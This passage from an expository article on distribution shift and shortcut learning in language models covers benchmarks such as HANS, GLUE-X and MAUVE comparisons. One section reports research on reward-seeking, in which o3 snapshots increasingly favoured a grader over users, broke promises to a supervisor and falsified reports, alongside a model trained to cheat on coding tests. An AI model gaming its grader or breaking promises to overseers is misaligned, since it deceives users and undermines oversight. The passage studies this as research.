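Each setting compares a fine-tuned model with an "oracle", which is the same base model trained on other prompts from the test setting. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and for each prompt GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The table averages the results over the three base models, and the percentages do not quite add up to 100%.

| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Won | Tied |
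|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's abstract reports a "73% average loss", the average of the three figures in the "lost" column. On average, the models lost 73% of their head-to-head comparisons with a better-placed rival. The figure is not a drop in accuracy, which the study did not measure.

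Two equally good models that tie 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so the 44% loss rate for time is only a slight disadvantage. The experiment's design partly explains why it is so small. For a test on month 7, the rival trained on a random sample from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its training prompts came from month 7, and the older model had trained on some of the same months. The loss rate still tended to grow with the delay between training and test, as did the shift measured by MAUVE.

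The results for user groups and places are much more one-sided. The rival was trained only on data from the test group, and it won nearly every comparison that was not a tie. A small but consistent difference could produce this result, because a win does not show how much better an answer was. The researchers read sample prompts and found that heavy users often sent the same template with different contents, so a rival may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. Language may also have contributed, since one sample prompt from Paris is in French despite the filter for English.

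The study is good evidence that a small model fine-tuned on one group's prompts serves another group worse than a model fine-tuned for that group. The base models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each fine-tuning set had 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Larger size did not help within that range, since the 14-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often than the 7-billion-parameter one across time and user groups. The results do not carry over directly to the largest current models, which learn from far more varied data. They also depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that model judges have limitations.

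### Noise

Noise changes the form of a text without changing its correct label. A review that calls a film "delihgtful" is as positive as one that spells the word correctly. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites work in which even small changes in punctuation altered a model's output. It also cites a study of clinical and other specialised text in which typing errors, missing words and bad grammar significantly lowered performance. The survey gives no figures for either finding.

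By the total variation bound, typing errors in one text in five can lower average accuracy by at most 20 points. If the errors made the sentiment word in those texts unrecognisable, Model A from the studio example would have to guess, as it did with new sentiment words, and would lose only 8 points.

Whether a change counts as noise depends on the task. Rewording a review does not change its sentiment, but if a language model does the rewording, the correct answer to who wrote it may change. MAGE includes a test set of texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5, all of which were labelled machine-written, even when the original was human. Shen and colleagues report that their detector's chance of ranking a random machine text above a random human one fell from 98.2% on the ordinary test set to 78.2% on this one. The paraphrased texts also came from four datasets absent from the training data, so paraphrasing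 was not the only cause of the drop.

### Changed and unseen labels

Labels can differ between training and test in two ways. The same text may get a different label, which is a concept shift, or the test may include a label that never occurred in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* treats both as one kind of shift and illustrates the second with a classifier trained on cats and dogs and then tested on a fox.

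Detectors of AI-written text can also meet texts whose correct label they lack. A detector with only the labels "human" and "machine" cannot correctly label a text that a person and a model wrote together, for which FAID has a third label. If such texts make up 30% of the test, the detector's accuracy on the three-label task cannot exceed 70%, however well it handles the rest. Unlike a new domain, an unseen label guarantees errors unless the classifier can decline to answer.

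Concept shifts are harder to notice because the names of the labels stay the same. The weakest task in GLUE-X probably contains one. The training set, CoLA, labels sentences as acceptable English or not. For the new test set, Yang and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams, labelling right answers acceptable and wrong answers unacceptable. One unacceptable example asks whether there is a post office nearby and gives the reply "Yes, there isn't." This reply is wrong because its two halves contradict each other, and other exam answers can be wrong because they do not suit the context. "Unacceptable" therefore seems to have a broader meaning in the test data than in the training data.

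The scores are consistent with this. The task's metric is a correlation, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. ELECTRA-large fell from 74.3 on CoLA to 37.9 on the exam questions. People scored 59.0, by far their lowest score on the eight tasks, although all had a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country. If educated readers apply CoLA's standard and often disagree with the exam's answers, part of the model's drop probably comes from the labels, though GLUE-X counts the whole drop as a failure to generalise.

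### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts seen in training. In SCAN, a dataset that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. Suppose the training data contain "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", but never "jump" with another word. The test command is "jump twice", and the correct output is two jumps. Both words appear in training, but their combination has probability zero in the training distribution.

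People find new combinations trivial to handle, but the survey by Yang and colleagues cites studies from 2020 and 2021 in which the best neural networks of the time struggled with them. Length was a related difficulty, since a long problem often combines the same steps as a short one, only more of them. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) described the large models of its day as unable to generalise from short problems to longer ones.

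Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested generalisation to new places and to longer paths separately. They trained small Transformers (the standard architecture of language models) from scratch to find a shortest path on a grid with some connections blocked. Training had two steps. In the first, the models learned which points are connected from ten million random walks across all the maps. After this step, they always produced valid paths but never a shortest one.

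In the second step, the models learned shortest paths of up to 20 moves on a single map with 2,000 points. Each question gave a start and an end point, and the models had to answer with a string of compass directions, without intermediate reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on other maps and on longer paths.

The models succeeded more than 90% of the time on other maps, with paths of up to 20 moves. The random walks had covered these maps, so only the task of finding shortest paths on them was new. The models had practised this skill only on the training map and applied it to the others.

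The models did much worse on longer paths, even on the training map. Their success rate was 77.4% for paths of 21 to 30 moves and 53.0% for paths of 31 to 40. Longer paths give more chances for a mistake, which could explain the drop, so Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts, each within the training length, and posed them to the models as separate questions.

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
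|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved, if both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The parts became only a little harder as the paths grew. What fell sharply was the chance of solving the whole path when the model could solve both parts. The figures for the longer group fit together as follows, where the last term covers whole paths that the model solved despite failing on a part:

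0.796 × 0.589 + 0.061 = 0.530

If the middle figure had stayed at 0.811, the success rate would have been about 71%. Most of the decline therefore comes from a failure to put the parts together.

Other ways of training and questioning the models did not remove the problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, never beat the best result of ordinary training on examples. Generating ten answers and choosing the shortest raised the success rate, but the rate still fell as length increased, even when the researchers accepted any valid route to the goal.

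Adding paths of 32 and 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, helped far more, raising success on paths of 30 moves to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 and 24 moves helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and paths of 80 moves made performance worse. On new maps, with the same small number of training examples, models succeeded 94% of the time if every example was a different question, but 82% if each question came with 32 different solutions.

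The experiment isolates one cause of failure that ordinary benchmarks mix with many others. Its models had only eight layers and had to answer directly, so the success rates do not measure how far current models can extend a solution when they can reason step by step.

### Measuring a shift before testing a model

A researcher can describe all of these shifts, like the difference in vocabulary between technology and biology texts, before testing any model, and can often measure them too. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues measured how many words the training and test sets share. They also used the maximum mean discrepancy, which adds together the average similarity of texts within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It is about zero for two samples from the same source. Performance in GLUE-X tended to fall further as the shift grew.

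Such numbers are less reliable for comparing shifts of different kinds. In the prompt study, MAUVE ranked the shift between user groups as the smallest of the three, yet the models lost twice as often across user groups as over time. Two other measures, one of them a simple count of shared word sequences, gave the same ranking. A fourth, based on how well the fine-tuned model predicts the new prompts, put the shift between user groups slightly below a random split.

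The shortest-path study is a more extreme case. Neither the test on new maps nor the test on longer paths shares any questions with the training set, so the total variation distance between training and test questions is 1 in both. Yet the models succeeded on more than 90% of questions in one test and on as few as 53% in the other.

The change in performance also depends on which distribution is used for training and which for testing. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) used puzzles on grids of different sizes, with the same families of rules in training and test. Three types of small model lost between 40.4 and 58.5 points when trained on small grids and tested on large ones. With the sizes swapped, two of them lost only 13.6 and 6 points, and the third gained 11.1. Total variation distance and MAUVE are symmetric, so each would give the same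 value in both cases.

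## Problems in the feature distribution

A feature-distribution problem begins during training, before the model is tested on a different distribution. Yang and colleagues give an example from reading comprehension, in which the answer to a question is a date and the passage contains only one. A model can find the answer by working out what the passage reports or by copying the date. Both methods are always right as long as every training passage has a single date, but they can give different answers when a passage has two.

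### How a model learns a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, which depends only on the answers that the model gives. Let f be a model that understands the passage and g a model that copies the date. If they give the same answers to all n training questions, then

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is again the loss. The training error provides no reason to prefer f. More data from the same source would not help, since the new passages would have single dates too.

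When the training data does not determine which feature a model relies on, the choice depends on other factors, including the training method, the architecture and what the model learned beforehand. In the experiments on margins described earlier, ordinary training favoured a shortcut even though a stable feature predicted every label. A network that receives words without their order cannot learn a rule that depends on order. Models usually rely on a feature that predicts the label well and is easy to learn. For example, spotting the only date in a passage is much easier than understanding an event.

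Real data seldom produce a perfect tie, but a near-tie causes the same problem. If f and g disagree on a share δ of the inputs, their accuracies differ by at most δ, because wherever they agree they are both right or both wrong. When δ is tiny, replacing g with f barely improves training accuracy.

The same bound explains why an in-distribution test does not expose the shortcut. Test questions from the training distribution have the same δ, so f and g get nearly the same score. For textual inference, *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) notes that such a test overestimates models that exploit accidental clues, because the clues help just as much in the test. The average score hides the problem, but if the held-back data contain some exceptions, a researcher who knows which feature to look for can score them separately, as Štefánik and colleagues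 did with questions from SQuAD.

### Annotation artefacts

The best-documented shortcuts are in textual inference, and they result from how researchers collected the data. SNLI's crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that there were at least three people on the dock, the neutral one was that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one was that she was not taking money for them.

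Gururangan and colleagues showed that workers' habits in writing such sentences left clues to the label. They call these clues annotation artefacts.

| Label | Typical clues in the hypothesis | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "at least" | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "favorite", clauses of purpose | Add a plausible detail |
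| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Negate the premise or swap its subject or activity |

Hypothesis length, as described earlier, is another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

None of these clues requires the premise, so Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a similar dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

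Newer models can still use clues in the hypothesis alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained the language model ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, where chance is 33.3%. The words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. Román Jaimes argues that the baseline for judging whether a model can do inference should be 61.6% rather than 33.3%. Even that may be too low, since the much simpler classifier of 2018 reached 67.0%, though on a different part of SNLI.

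A hypothesis-only score measures how well the clues predict the label, but it does not show that a model given both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They concluded that such models depend heavily on the artefacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but the Easy examples may also be easier for a model that reasons properly, and 72.7% is far above chance.

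### The HANS test

Some shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis of this kind is an entailment about 96% of the time (8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)). But a hypothesis can consist entirely of words from the premise without following from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

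*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models had learned this rule or one of two narrower versions of it.

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
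| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

A model can rely on these heuristics with little loss of training accuracy. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The set has 392,702 examples in all, so a model that misclassified only those 261 would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. On an ordinary test set of 10,000 examples, it would make about seven extra mistakes. A model could even classify about half of the exceptions correctly by using another shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model could learn to label that pattern a contradiction.

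McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which each heuristic is right half the time. They generated the pairs from templates and chose nouns and verbs that make sense together in any combination, so that a model could not guess the answer from how plausible a sentence was.

Four models trained on MNLI, among them BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored between 67.0% and 84.1% on MNLI's own test set, with BERT the highest. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer. When the heuristics were wrong, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, where chance is 50%. BERT did better on some sentence types. For example, it scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. When the hypothesis swapped the subject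 and object of the premise, BERT scored 0%.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the training set, which had seldom shown that the distinction between subjects and objects matters for inference. The architecture also played some part, since a model that received parse trees did markedly better on two of the three heuristics than two other models with the same training data. The difficulty of the sentences does not explain the pattern. On a sample of HANS, crowd workers scored 76% and three linguists 97%, and the crowd workers did about equally well whether the heuristics were right or wrong. BERT also had the necessary grammar, as an earlier study had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects.

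Adding 30,000 pairs of the same types as those in HANS to the training set, an increase of about 8%, made most of the models very good at HANS. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same (84.4%, up from 84.1%). But when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the additions, BERT sometimes picked up a new shortcut. In one case, the additions still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses. BERT then got 0% on passive premises that did, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

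### Sentence structure and subject area

BERT had little pretraining by current standards. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a related shortcut in much larger models, in which the model associates a prompt's grammatical form with its subject area. If many geography questions have the form "Where is Paris located?", a model may learn that this form calls for the name of a country. A model still answered "France" when given "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech.

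The researchers define form by such sequences, which they call syntactic templates. A template is a potential shortcut if it appears much more often in one subject area than in the data as a whole. The researchers wrote five versions of each prompt to separate form from meaning.

| Version | Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same | Same | "Where is Paris located?" |
| Synonym | Same | Same | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" |
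| Antonym | Same | Changed | "Where is Paris undefined?" |
| Disfluent | Same | Destroyed | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" |
| Paraphrase | Changed | Same | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" |

#### Models trained on a known link

In the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues built the link between form and subject into the training data. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each type of fact its own sentence form. They kept the wording neutral so that only the form indicated the subject. For example, they wrote simply that a place has "a fundamental association with" its country. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models already trained on three trillion tokens of text, on 21,606 such examples.

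In the test, a model had to complete a fact in its usual form and in a form borrowed from another subject area. The correct answer was the same in both forms, so a model that knew the fact and ignored the form would be equally accurate with either. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models with the usual form, then with the borrowed one.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
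|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the exact wording, a borrowed form lowered scores by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model's score fell the most. In the antonym row, the models completed the fact about 90% of the time even though the sentence denied the connection, so its meaning had little effect on their completions.

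The disfluent row fits this explanation less well. These prompts keep the whole sequence of parts of speech, but the models still failed on most of them, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an unusual example. If the models had used the sequence of parts of speech as a shortcut, accuracy in the usual form should have stayed high, as the paper's own criteria for detecting the problem require. The models seem to have relied on something broader, such as the general phrasing of a fluent sentence.

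#### Models already in use

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models with prompts from FlanV2, a collection of training data that phrases each task in a fixed set of ways. They could not observe which phrasings were paired with which inputs in training, so they inferred this from performance. They counted a phrasing as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then tested the model again with synonymous phrasings.

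| Synonym version | Sentiment of tweets | Textual inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

These drops are weaker evidence than those in the training experiment. The in-domain phrasings are by definition the ones with which the model succeeded, and a close variant of a successful prompt will tend to succeed too, whatever the reason. A model that was sensitive to wording would also show a drop, even if it had not linked any form to a subject. Some of the samples also look tiny, since all four of Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on the sentiment task are multiples of one sixth, and all four of GPT-4o-mini's are multiples of one eighth.

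Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative, because only OLMo-2 is known to have been trained on these datasets. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and all the models they did test are now well behind the best. The training experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a well-pretrained model this kind of shortcut, but it is not known how often current models have it.

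### From a correlation to its use

HANS can detect only the heuristics that its designers thought of in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search, and they also check whether a classifier uses the correlations that turn up. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never".
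2. The researchers run the code on labelled examples and keep the patterns that correlate with a label, provided that the correlation reappears in a separate part of the data.
3. They look at examples in which a pattern is present but suggests the wrong label. If the classifier does not choose that label more often there than in examples without the pattern, they discard the pattern.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the label. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower its probability for the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average.

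On MNLI the search produced ten patterns, including three kinds of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and one based on the hypothesis's length. A BERT classifier used nine of them and a RoBERTa classifier used six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten, yet neither model used it. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, so a list of correlations in the data would not have shown that they used different patterns.

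RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pretraining, is also less vulnerable to the heuristics that HANS tests for. After ordinary training on MNLI, it scored 74.5% on HANS overall. BERT scored about 52%, barely more than it would have got by always answering "entailment".

Sentiment served as a control. The search found ten words in each of two collections of film reviews that correlated strongly with the label, but the classifier relied on none of the 13 that occurred often enough to test. It may still have responded to words of praise and blame, because each edit had to preserve the sentiment and so left other evidence of the reviewer's opinion, which was enough for the classifier.

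The method can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a line of code, such as a topic or a style. Six of the 100 edits sampled did not preserve the correct label, and an edit may change more than the pattern it targets. When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

### A case from reinforcement learning

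In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers intend the model to do what they and its users want, but it could instead learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and the intended model produce the same outputs, just as the date-copier and the reader give the same answers.

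Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to pull the two apart. They did not simply describe the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise a test. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present the preferences as fact. In one set, the grader rewards a certain style of Python code and users prefer the alternative. A second copy of the model learned from documents that say the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style:

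gap = rate(grader rewards it, users do not) − rate(users prefer it, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The documents have to describe both the grader and the users, because a model that has learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same style and adopt it for their sake.

The researchers applied this method to four snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a fuller account, describes 36 fine-tuned copies of each snapshot, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other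 parties changed much less.

Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
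| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. The 87% figure is close to the late snapshot's rate before it had seen any of the documents. The documents mainly made the late snapshot honest when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

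Two checks support the method. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please a known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. But on three longer or more complicated tests, it failed to identify the model trained to please users.

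The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the model's expectations about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of grader awareness in newer models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but a model may be aware of a grader without acting on that awareness.

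Whether "shortcut" is the right word depends on what counts as the correct output. Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to a well-known classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of the disease. In both cases, two targets coincide in training and the model learns the unintended one. But the hospital is a property of the image that only correlates with the label, while the grader's verdict is not part of the input and serves as the label in reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model is therefore correct by the training signal, and has learned a shortcut only relative to what the developers intended.

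McCoy and colleagues could correct the overlap heuristic by adding examples in which it gave the wrong answer. But adding training examples can't penalise a model that correctly predicts its grader, because the grader will reward it on those examples too. Reward-seeking is therefore a feature-distribution problem in a broad sense, but more varied data can't be expected to fix it.

### Is a predictive feature an error?

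One could argue that relying on a predictive feature is not a mistake until the distribution changes. In the studio example, following the studio's name was the most accurate policy in training. Gururangan and colleagues partly agree, since an artefact does not make any single example incorrect and the problem is the mix of examples. They also warn against deleting the Easy examples, because some teach real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

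Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) support the objection mathematically in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They study a simplified problem in which part of the input correlates with the label, and methods that predict from an input's similarity to the training examples. They prove that any such method that generalises well must use the correlation. A method can avoid using it by treating almost all inputs as dissimilar, but it then memorises the training examples and generalises to almost nothing else.

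The objection is correct about average error on unchanged data, but averages can hide people for whom the correlation already fails. The model that follows the studio's name is wrong about every training review in which the name and the verdict disagree. Ravuru and Srivastava report uneven performance in a BERT classifier of toxic comments. Its average accuracy was 92.6%, but when they grouped the comments by their correct label and by the identity they mentioned, such as a religion, its accuracy in the worst group was 59.0%.

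A shortcut can also make a model overconfident. Wang and colleagues generated profiles of 20,000 imaginary people, in which a surname determined details such as the city of birth with probability ρ and the details were otherwise random. They trained models on some of the profiles and taught them to answer "I don't know" about people outside that set. The higher ρ was, the less often the models gave this answer about other people they had not seen, even though the names followed the same distribution as in training. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better. Methods for detecting invented answers, for instance from a model's uncertainty, also became much less reliable as ρ rose.

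Whether those answers are errors depends on what the user wants. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, but it isn't knowledge of the person. Much larger models show a related pattern on real questions. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 factual questions and checked how often the names in each question and answer occurred in the same Wikipedia articles. The closer the association, the more confident the models were, even when the answer was wrong.

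## How sharp the division is

Computer vision researchers divide distribution shifts much as Yang and colleagues divide OOD problems, but they also define the categories with formulas. These formulas apply to the film-review examples and help explain why the survey classifies some cases inconsistently.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates the features that cause a label from those that do not. A picture of an aeroplane gets the label "airplane" whatever colour the aeroplane is and whether it is flying or on the ground, so colour and surroundings are non-causal features. The paper assumes that every causal feature value occurs in both the training and test distributions and goes with the same labels in both. Under this assumption, only non-causal features can make generalisation hard.

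Let p(z) be the probability of a non-causal feature value z in training, and q(z) its probability in the test. Ye and colleagues sort these values into two sets:

- S contains the values that occur in only one of the distributions, so that p(z) q(z) = 0;
- T contains the values that occur in both, so that p(z) q(z) ≠ 0.

Each set has its own measure. For features with separate values, such as words, the formulas are

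diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over S

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over T and, inside, over the labels y.

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that hardly ever occur in one of the distributions.

A classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches faces diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, produces correlation shift, because the colour associated with one class of digits in training is mostly associated with the other class in the test. Diversity shift resembles the data half of the survey's taxonomy, which includes new vocabularies, and correlation shift resembles the feature half, which includes shortcuts. But neither formula depends on a model, so correlation shift measures how misleading a possible shortcut has become, whether or not any model relies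 on it.

The assumption about causal features is strong. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point to studies in which models generalised better when they used all the available inputs than when they used only the causal ones. They attribute this to hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable influences both the inputs and the label. They prove that if that variable shifts, a model has to learn some relationships specific to one environment.

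### The measures on the earlier examples

In the studio example, each studio's name appears in half of the reviews, in training and test alike. Both names therefore belong to T, and the diversity shift is 0. The name agrees with the label 95% of the time in training and 10% in the test, so for either name the inner sum is

|0.95 − 0.10| + |0.05 − 0.90| = 1.70

and the correlation shift is

½ × (0.5 × 1.70 + 0.5 × 1.70) = 0.85.

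This equals the total variation distance found earlier. The two are always equal when a feature is equally common in both distributions and only its labels change.

In the other worked example, film reviews fall from 90% to 10% of the mixture and book reviews rise from 10% to 90%. Suppose half of the reviews in each genre are positive. Both genres occur in both distributions, so the diversity shift is 0. The proportion of positive reviews in each genre doesn't change, so every difference in the second formula is 0, which makes the correlation shift 0 as well. The classifier's accuracy still falls by 16 points.

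| Change | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Total variation | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studios' fortunes reverse | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Model A: 0; Model B: 85 points |
| 40% of reviews use new sentiment words | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | Model A: 16 points; Model B: 0 |
| Mix of films and books reverses | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 16 points |

Neither measure counts a change in how common a familiar feature is if the feature keeps its labels. The total variation distance does, through the term ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)| summed over T, which is 0.8 for the two genres. This term also accounts for the missing 0.20 in the second row, because adding new sentiment words makes the old ones less common.

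(Strictly, the second row breaks the rules. Words such as "delightful" are causal features, which Ye and colleagues assume never to be new. Their method of estimation does not separate causal features from others, though, so it would aim at the figure of 0.20.)

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes spurious correlation, unseen data shift and "low-data drift", in which some values of an attribute are rare in the training data but not in the test data. Low-data drift covers much of what the two-way division leaves out. Ye and colleagues describe the three categories as very similar to their own two, but low-data drift can leave both of their measures at 0.

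This gap may matter more for language models than for the image classifiers that Ye and colleagues studied. *Contextures* (2025) argues that, for large pretrained models, it is enough to study subpopulation shift, in which everything that can occur in the test could also have occurred in training. Under such a shift, if the labels stay the same, the correlation shift is 0, but the diversity shift may be above 0 because its formula also counts features that occur only in training. For example, a classifier trained on the original mixture and tested only on book reviews has a diversity shift of ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. The value is the same for a classifier trained only on book reviews and tested on the mixture, although only this second classifier is tested on a genre absent from its training data.

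Methods that inspect the model also do poorly under subpopulation shifts. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. On each of its three subpopulation datasets, at most one algorithm ranked the models well (a rank correlation above 0.7), and many produced rankings that were negatively correlated with the true ones. A possible reason is that models are overconfident on particular groups. For example, classifiers of celebrity photographs tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

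### Estimating the two shifts

Nobody has a list of all the features in a photograph or a text, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to find them. The network receives an example with its label and predicts whether it comes from the training or the test distribution. To predict this well, it has to extract features that differ between the two, either in frequency or in their connection with the label. They use the network to compress each example into eight numbers representing these features, estimate the density of each distribution in the resulting space, and treat regions where either density is nearly zero as S. They then apply the formulas to a random sample of points.

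Most of the image datasets had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. Colored MNIST had 0.00 and 0.55. Some datasets contained both, such as DomainNet with 0.43 and 0.08. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) objects that researchers usually study the two separately although real datasets combine them.

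The estimates are rough. Diversity shift can't exceed 1, but the estimate for Camelyon, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, was 1.07, with an error of 0.80. One split of PACS gave 0.81 with one network and 2.68 with another.

The published counts for two datasets allow a more direct check. In NICO, the task is to tell animals from vehicles, and the background is a shortcut. Pooling the two training sets, 30 of the 820 pictures taken on snow show animals, compared with 90 of 100 in the test, and the other three backgrounds have the same proportions or the reverse. The formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86 for the background. The network's estimate was 0.24. For CelebA, where gender is a shortcut to hair colour, the same calculation gives 0.44 and the estimate was 0.29. The estimates therefore put NICO slightly below CelebA, while the counts put it far above. (Ye and colleagues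 kept the training sets separate when they trained the network, which may account for some of the difference.)

Even so, the method detects correlation shift, which simpler measures miss. On versions of Colored MNIST, the maximum mean discrepancy, which GLUE-X used to compare texts, was 0.01 under the strongest correlation shift and 1.00 under a diversity shift. The first value is low because the measure compares inputs without their labels, and swapping the colours of the two classes hardly changes the overall mix of shapes and colours.

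### Do the two shifts need different methods?

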